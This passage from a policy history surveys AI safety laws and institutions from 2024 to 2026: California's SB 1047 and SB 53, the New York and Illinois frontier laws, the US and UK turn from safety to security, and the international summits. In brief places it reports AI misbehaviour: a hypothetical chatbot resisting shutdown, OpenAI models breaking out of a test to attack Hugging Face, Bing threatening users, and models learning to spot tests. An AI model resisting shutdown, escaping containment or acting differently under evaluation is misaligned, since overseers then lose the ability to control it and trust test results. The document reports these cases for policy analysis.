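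| What must they do? | Pass set tests and file before launch | Nothing, though it recommends detailed measures | Notify users, manage risks, report on the largest models | Cooperate with the government |
| Who checks? | The CAC | Nobody, unless regulators adopt it as a benchmark | The science ministry | The government can investigate |
| What follows a breach? | Suspension, and penalties under other laws | Nothing | Orders, then fines of up to 30 million won after the grace period | Advice, and possibly publicity |

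Suppose a company's own tests find that a new chatbot resists being shut down, and the company wants to release it anyway. In China, the chatbot could pass the required tests, because they examine its answers and don't check whether operators can turn it off. In South Korea, if the model was large enough, the company would have to reduce the risk and report to the ministry, and would face a fine of at most $20,000 if it ignored an order. In Japan, officials could ask the company to reconsider the release.

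## 2024 to 2026: frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophe and allowed the state to sue those that didn't. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a weaker law, Senate Bill 53, that relies mainly on disclosure. New York and Illinois then passed laws modelled on it.

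### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million to train, along with some expensive modifications of them. Developers would have had to:

1. write a safety plan before training, protect the model from theft, and be able to promptly shut down every copy they controlled;
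2. assess before release whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure doing $500 million in damage;
3. hold the model back if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained;
4. hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
5. report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat offence.

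Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation?* describes an early version of the bill that would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department. It would also have required operators of computing clusters to check who was buying large amounts of computing power for training, and why. Legislators later replaced the division with a board but kept the customer checks.

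Few AI policies are linked as directly to a warning as this bill. In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill, which means helping to write it and campaigning for it. One of this bill's three sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that had published the extinction statement the year before.

### The dispute and the veto

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules on this subject. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

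Other opponents included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and three well-known AI researchers, Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun. They worried most about open-source models, because a developer that publishes its model's weights can't control what others do with them but might still be held liable for the damage. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress intervened too, which is unusual for a state bill, as Pho (2026) recounts in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In an open letter led by Zoe Lofgren, they wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

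Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was being used for something risky, and he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

The first objection explains little about what he did next, because the law he signed a year later has the same compute threshold and most of its duties apply to even fewer companies. But his demand for evidence shaped what followed in California.

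### Whether to wait for evidence

AI changes so quickly that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), calls this an evidence dilemma.

The case for waiting has support well beyond the AI companies. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz argued that lawmakers should first understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that there is no past data for calibrating estimates of the risk from general AI. Seventeen academics, including Li, wrote in 2024 that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. This is a sensible position on bans, because banning a model's release does serious harm if the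 feared danger turns out to be imaginary.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that demanding evidence before regulating can prevent that evidence from being collected. Companies hold much of it and have reasons to keep it private. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also advise firms not to write down the dangers they notice, because the documents may later be used in court.

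Past experience can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before it exploded.

Casper and colleagues answer by distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information at little cost.

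They propose 15 goals of this kind, most of which concern documentation. Developers would register their models with the government and document each model's intended uses, internal and independent risk assessments, plans for reducing risk, monitoring after release, security, use of computing power and shutdown procedures. Regulators would see the full documents, and the public would see redacted copies. Courts could compare a company's documents with its competitors', which would make it risky for any company to do less than the others. The remaining goals are government institutes to study AI, labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports.

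Casper and colleagues respond to the complaint that all this would burden developers by saying that the leading companies have already promised to do much of it. They answer the fear that the information would be used to justify stricter laws by arguing that a democracy shouldn't need protecting from its own access to facts.

Both replies are convincing, though the paper also relies on a comparison with the tobacco and oil industries, which called for more research in order to delay regulation. That history is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence, and five of the seventeen academics had company ties that their article left out. But it doesn't show that asking for more evidence about AI is wrong. Casper and colleagues also don't specify how much evidence would justify a substantive rule, the question on which SB 1047 had failed. The bill combined a substantive rule, a ban on risky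 releases, with requirements for incident reports and audits. Newsom's argument was reasonable against the ban but weak against the other requirements.

### "Trust but verify"

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked a group of experts to help the state write better rules. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, while Republicans in Congress were trying to stop states from regulating AI.

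The experts took no position on any particular bill. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies manage their own risks but disclose how they do it, and outsiders get the means to check. This approach spared opponents of SB 1047 a state power to block releases and gave the bill's supporters an official acknowledgement that companies' word was not enough. The experts also found that AI capabilities had "rapidly improved" since the governor vetoed SB 1047, according to the news article *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*.

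Three weeks later Wiener rewrote SB 53, a smaller bill he had already introduced. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits the experts' recommendations for the new provisions and repeats their phrase, so the link from the expert report to the law is well documented. SB 53 is less directly linked to the warnings of 2023 than SB 1047 was, but its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user.

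### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks, much like the ones promised at Seoul. The framework must also explain how they protect unreleased models. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

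Every covered developer must also publish a short report on each new model, and the large ones must add a summary of their risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

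The law forbids companies to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for such reports. But only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents qualify for these protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces this restriction to late amendments. An engineer outside the safety team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal acts and so may not cover reports of a serious danger that breaks no law.

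| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release while an unreasonable risk remains | No ban |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | No such duty |
| Independent audit | Every year | None |
| Dedicated regulator | A Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Sellers of computing power | Must check customers who could train large models | No such duty |
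| Largest fine | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

The new law addresses roughly half of Casper and colleagues' goals. It leaves out registration, independent assessment, monitoring after release, computing power and shutdown procedures. Winshell reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) that legislators weakened the bill after the industry lobbied them. Newsom said the law "does a little, not enough", as quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The advocacy group mainly objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must wait for press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law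 provides only "disclosure of intentions".

That judgement is slightly too harsh, because a company that breaks its own published framework also breaks the law. SB 53 turned the main Seoul promise, which no government could enforce, into a legal duty. But each company still writes the rules it must follow, and can weaken them if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. If Anthropic had put its old promise to pause into such a framework, it could have lawfully deleted the promise in the same way.

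Some conservatives consider disclosure the right place to start. Bailey (2026) argues in *Regulating the Frontier*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, that disclosure suits a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. This first version was closer to SB 1047 and, as the Carnegie Endowment noted, would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain severe risks. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum fines by 90% and replaced much of the text with wording from SB 53.

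Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315. All three laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins, shows the main differences, as do the statutes.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
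|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits a year later |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who handle critical risks | No special protection | Same as California |
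| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's main addition is DIGIT, a permanent office to run the law, which is part of the state's financial regulator. Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and the office opened registration on 10 November. A week later the attorney general set up a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

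*New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that the incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law, so the public won't see them. Secrecy makes sense for unfixed security flaws, but the exemption also prevents journalists and researchers from using the reports to judge whether the law works. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York at least pass the reports to other states through a secure system that financial regulators already use.

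The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit, which the other two laws do not. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

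TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to Carson (2026) in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. The criticism is fair, because the law sets no safety standard for auditors to apply. They will mostly check whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. Auditors with the right skills are also scarce. The delay until 2028 gives auditors about a year and a half to prepare, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

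The Illinois sponsors cited events more than forecasts. Representative Daniel Didech mentioned an attack involving AI on a water utility and Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos model to the public because it was too good at hacking. Anthropic supported the bill and sent representatives to the signing.

Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, and believe their laws therefore set a national standard without Congress. Opponents object to states setting that standard. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), published by Andreessen Horowitz, argues that the Constitution leaves the national AI market to Congress, and that states may not impose costs outside their borders that far exceed the local benefits. The lawmakers' claim to have set a national standard gives this argument some support. But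 the laws apply to only a few very large companies, and Latham & Watkins expects a firm that already complies in California and New York to need only modest changes for Illinois, apart from the audit. State laws would be much harder to defend if all fifty states passed different ones.

### SB 53's first year

Companies have published frameworks. Anthropic released one for the Californian law shortly before it took effect, and in May 2026 OpenAI matched its practices to the state's requirements. There is no official count of frameworks, since California doesn't register the developers the law covers and they post frameworks on their own websites. The state's first summary of incident reports is due in 2027. No fine under the law had become public by 6 December 2026.

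An early dispute showed how hard it could be to enforce rules that companies write themselves and can often interpret in their own favor. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model with strong hacking abilities, without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous.

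In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. According to Pho, the state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. This is because the law counts loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, and other harm only if it results from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer can count without any injury, but not during a test designed to bring out such behaviour. SB 1047 would probably have required a report, because it covered models acting on their own in ways that increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener now says the governor should have signed that bill.

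This is a serious flaw in a law meant to resolve the evidence dilemma. Near misses are the evidence that lawmakers lack, and California requires almost no reports of them. A lower threshold would bring in many trivial cases that someone would have to sort, but aviation regulators have managed that for decades.

Singer and colleagues say that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They want more and better outside evaluators. They are also concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which a model helps to build its successor. Companies must publish a report when they release a model, so the public learns much less about a model used only inside the company.

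They still call SB 53 a critical first step. They aren't neutral, since one of them, Cuéllar, helped lead the 2025 expert group and has since joined Anthropic, but that makes their list of the law's weaknesses more credible.

### Newsom reconsiders

The incidents of 2026 changed the governor's position. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to draft stronger rules, including a version of the shutdown requirement he had vetoed, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. He also told them to speed up the implementation of two new laws on auditors. One creates a voluntary system of state-approved verifiers, and the other creates a mandatory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited, as Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

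The agencies' recommendations came out two months later. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main ones:

- The state, instead of the companies, would set baseline safety standards.
- Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more kinds of incident.
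- The state could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency.
- It could also cap recursive self-improvement.

One of the four outside advisers was Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and was among the seventeen academics who had asked for strong evidence before highly committal policies. Several of the proposals go further than SB 1047, but Newsom has called his veto of that bill "the right decision at the time", quoted in Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). That is defensible for the ban on risky releases, since the evidence later got much stronger, but harder to defend for the reporting duty, which would have helped the state gather that evidence. He may also have changed position for political reasons, because many people expect him to run for president in 2028.

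None of the recommendations binds a company yet. In early December Newsom said he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could start preparing for bills that legislators had not yet passed, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). He leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign the bills. Californian laws usually take effect the January after they pass, so these would take effect in January 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent.

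## 2025: Washington and London turn from safety to growth and security

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, a few hours after becoming president. This ended the only federal rule requiring companies to report on their largest models. Britain had no such rule. Labour had won the 2024 election promising a binding law on the most powerful models, but its ministers had not introduced one by December 2026.

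### What survived the repeal

Republicans had promised the repeal in their 2024 platform because they thought the order hindered innovation and forced left-wing ideas on developers. Three days after the repeal, Trump signed an order that made American "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy. Officials had 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and drop whatever conflicted with the new aim.

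| Part of Biden's AI policy | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Reports on the largest models and computer clusters | Ended, with the permanent regulation unfinished |
| Checks by federal agencies on their own AI | The White House kept them in revised form for "high-impact" uses |
| Voluntary testing agreements with developers | Continued |
| NIST's risk framework | Stayed, still voluntary |
| Limits on selling advanced chips to China | Stayed at first, though Trump later allowed some sales |

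The reporting rule was the only one of these measures that put a duty on AI developers. The checks on agencies' own systems came from the ethics side of the debate and lasted partly because they put little burden on companies.

### Vance in Paris

France hosted the next AI summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Vice-President JD Vance told an audience that included many AI executives that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, and that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". He added that safety concerns wouldn't all disappear, but that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. This was the economist George Stigler's old argument that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit.

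About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused. A British spokesman said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

The refusals did little harm to safety policy, because the statement was not binding. It also contained much less about catastrophic risk than the Bletchley Declaration, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity for that reason.

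### Two institutes change their names

On 14 February Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on the use of AI in weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and would have a new team working on criminal misuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI would be the companies' main government contact for voluntary tests, mostly on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models and oppose foreign rules that burdened American firms.

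The new name may have helped the American institute survive. Dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, had asked Congress to keep the institute, but Kara Frederick, who became a special assistant to Trump, had called the term "AI safety" "radioactive in some very conservative circles". Ritchie and colleagues, who quote her, suggest that Britain may have renamed its institute to match its allies' language, and think the British institute's basic objectives stayed the same.

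The AI Security Institute's later work supports them. By February 2026 an alignment research fund it runs had £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects. The institute has since tested whether models would sabotage safety research, and it examined the Chinese model Kimi K3 with CAISI. People worried about loss of control therefore kept most of the government support they had, while those worried about discrimination lost a possible ally in each government.

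### What the Action Plan kept

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Most of its 90 or so measures were about growth: faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI, support for open models and fewer regulations. But the Action Plan also acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes its behaviour hard to predict.

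America's AI Action Plan proposed a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness. It also called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test leading models for national security risks and recruit more researchers. Federally funded laboratories would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers, which would make it harder for anyone to build a virus from an AI's instructions.

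Although the administration had mocked hand-wringing about safety, it was willing to fund some of the research that safety researchers had been requesting since the open letter of 2015. However, the plan placed no safety duties on AI developers.

### The attempts to stop state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband funding, because the Senate's rules for budget bills exclude measures that aren't mainly about money. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, feared the ban would undermine her state's protections for children and musicians. She negotiated it down to five years with some exceptions, then abandoned the compromise.

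On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the ban. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove the ban once they knew they had lost. Still, many Republican governors and state attorneys general had objected to it, and a second attempt to pass it, through the annual defence bill, failed in December.

Trump then tried without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 used four means:

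- The Justice Department would set up a task force to sue states, for example on the ground that their AI laws interfere with trade between states.
- The Commerce Department would list the most burdensome state laws, and those states could lose some of their broadband money.
- Two federal regulators would consider whether their own powers could preempt (override) state rules on disclosure and on what models may say.
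- Presidential advisers would draft a bill for Congress that preempted many state AI laws but spared those on child safety.

None of these measures repeals a state law. The president can ask a court to strike one down, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork from other states, which made the argument about interstate trade harder to win. He can withhold a grant only as far as Congress has allowed.

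The Justice Department formed its task force in January 2026. By then California's frontier law was in force and New York's governor had signed that state's law. Illinois passed the strictest of the three six months later. The order may have discouraged legislators elsewhere, which is hard to measure, but it hasn't stopped the laws that deal with catastrophic risk.

### Britain's missing bill

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In July 2024 the King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws, repeated the promise in vaguer terms. Kyle had attacked Rishi Sunak for inaction, but in office he spoke of needing humility towards companies that outspent the whole British state on innovation. Ritchie and colleagues think ministers may have feared losing American investment. By January 2025 the prime minister,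 Keir Starmer, was promising to "test AI long before we regulate".

His successor, Andy Burnham, talked more about the dangers. Yet in the autumn of 2026 his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres to build it and copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, replied that this overstated the law. A developer that copies without permission risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban. Narayan's argument also does not cover models that come from abroad, as nearly all of the leading ones do.

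On 12 October Narayan sounded firmer. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government said it would consider using a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament to address loss of control and the reporting of near misses. A week later it tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the aim is to learn how AI incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations and consultation.

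Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly. If a power company relied on an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, and ministers could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions. She objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine this. If she is right about the clause's scope, Britain was seeking strong powers over some AI developers through a bill about hospitals and utilities, while saying publicly that it didn't need an AI law.

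The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. It lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of any duty to report incidents or any power to halt a release. The committee recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a frontier AI law on 6 December. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the best models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*), and he opposed compulsory independent testing before release. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law. Days earlier the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become normal.

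The fear of losing access has some basis, because Britain is a small market that a company could skip. But Smith cites research that found companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the European Union, compared with the United States. Britain has no frontier law and the EU has a demanding one, so the four-point difference suggests that such laws don't usually drive companies away, though the EU's larger market may make companies more willing to accept its rules. A British law that copied duties the companies already meet in California would give them even less reason to leave.

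### What the AI Security Institute can do without powers

The institute can ask for a model, test it, help the developer fix any problems it finds, and publish the results. It has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan's written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). It had studied over 30 advanced systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

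Its report of 1 December 2026 is a good example. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. From 10 to 13 November, the institute's staff tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

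| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. They faced no human defenders, and a set-up error gave them more access at the start than the AI Security Institute had intended. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) points out that OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards that limit hacking, so ordinary users would not get the same help. Even so, in April the institute had reported the first model able to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

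The test gave the public an outside check on OpenAI's judgement, and the institute agreed that both Astra models met the company's "Critical" level for hacking. It also gave officials a finding they could act on, and the National Cyber Security Centre warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that such models change the risk calculation for every organisation.

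But OpenAI had put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale about two weeks before the report came out. If the institute had thought the safeguards were too weak, it could have told the company and, if necessary, the public, but it couldn't have delayed the launch. The MPs' committee noted that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

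Officials fear that creating a regulator would end the institute's early access to American models. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, replies that Parliament can set terms for AI sold in Britain. The officials have a point about tests before release, because a company that postpones its British launch doesn't yet have to submit anything. Their argument is much weaker against a duty to report incidents once a model is on sale.

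### Why the two governments turned

The Trump administration argued that early rules would protect large companies, which can afford lawyers, and that start-ups couldn't cope with fifty different state laws. It also argued that China would not slow down just because America did, that existing laws against fraud and discrimination already applied to AI, and that government experts could test for weapons risks by agreement. Much of this is reasonable, and a single national law would be simpler. But the ban on state rules that the Senate rejected contained no national safety standard to replace them. The frontier laws also place most of their duties on very large companies, so they are a poor example of a burden on start-ups.

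Competition with China explains some of the turn, especially the plans for data centres. It can't explain the timing of the repeal, which Republicans had promised six months before DeepSeek's R1 model startled Washington. Trump also didn't always put competing with China first. In December 2025, three days before his order against state laws, he said Nvidia could sell China its H200 chips, which were far better than those it had been allowed to sell there. His advisers argued that such sales keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology.

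There is clearer evidence of lobbying's influence. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal testers, and by the end of the year Trump had ordered something close to it. Trump also made David Sacks, a technology investor, his AI adviser, and appointed Sriram Krishnan from Andreessen Horowitz, which had fought California's SB 1047. If hiring Ian Hogarth is evidence that the warnings influenced Sunak, these appointments are equally good evidence that investors influenced Trump.

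Most of the campaign money came later. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes most state regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. That was after the Senate vote, so its money can't have caused the repeal or the first attempt at a ban.

The AI industry also funded the other side, though not equally. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and opposes preemption. Anthropic later said that the group couldn't use this gift for election advertisements. By October the group had spent about $24 million on the midterm elections. More than half went to supporting Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and $3.5 million to supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote California's bills.

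Doubt about the warnings also mattered, and at least some of it was sincere. Sacks said in August 2025 that the predictions of doom had been wrong, because several companies were competing closely and no model had pulled far ahead by improving itself. He described the previous two years fairly, but the incidents of 2026 showed that they were a weak basis for predicting the next two.

Dependence on the United States best explains Britain's turn from safety. Ministers wanted American investment and models, and the institute they kept relied on American companies' goodwill to do its work. The shift towards security was real in both countries, since officials kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks and weapons after they had stopped talking about safety. The shift also suited both governments, because they could run those tests without imposing any duties on the companies.

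## 2024 to 2026: summits, treaties and the United Nations

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a statement about catastrophic risk from AI at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. About three times as many governments signed the statement from the Delhi summit in February 2026, which was mostly about access to AI and economic growth. Between the two summits, European and other governments agreed on a treaty about AI and human rights, which was not in force in December 2026. The United Nations set up a scientific panel and an annual conference, but neither can give governments orders.

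### How the summits changed subject

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, which gave safety, innovation and inclusion equal weight as aims. They also agreed to link their safety institutes in a network.

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said that models could pose severe risks if they substantially helped people make chemical or biological weapons, or if they could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds for such risks and to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris.

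This was the closest governments came to setting a common danger level. China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement, and governments adopted no thresholds in Paris, so each company still sets its own. The network of institutes did start work in November 2024 and has run joint tests of models. Its members dropped the word "safety" from its name a year later, after Britain and the United States did the same with their own institutes.

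| Summit | Who signed the main government text | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Severe risks from the most capable models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders), 27 and the EU (ministers) | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the United States and Britain | "Inclusive and sustainable" AI |
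| Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations | Access, skills and growth |

The United States, China and Britain all signed the Delhi declaration. They had little reason to refuse, since it consists of voluntary projects, such as a shared collection of tools for testing AI, and hardly covers catastrophic risk.

The summits changed subject partly because different countries were hosting them. India has few companies training frontier models and hundreds of millions of people who might benefit from using them, so its government had good reason to ask who gets access. Most of the countries that signed in Delhi had not been invited to Bletchley. But the United States and China had jointly acknowledged the problem of control at these summits, and the hosts after Seoul did not pursue it.

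### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley governments also commissioned a scientific report. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and it has continued even though the governments' interest in the subject has faded. More than 100 independent experts worked on the second full edition, published on 3 February 2026. They draft chapters from existing research, then take comments from outside reviewers and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The experts decide the final content, and they don't recommend particular policies.

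Governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line, which is slow but makes the findings harder to disown later. The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, doesn't need this approval. Its experts can therefore write more freely, but governments can also ignore their findings more easily. TIME reported that the United States declined to back the 2026 edition.

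The experts concluded that models had improved quickly at mathematics, coding and working on their own, but still failed at some simple tasks. Several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Models had also got better at telling a test from real use, which makes a reassuring test result less reliable. The experts judged that the models of the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, and reported wide disagreement about whether later models would have them.

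Less than six months later, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. The incident doesn't refute the experts' judgement, because people could still stop those models. But it shows how fast an annual report goes out of date, which is why Bengio's team has published shorter updates between editions.

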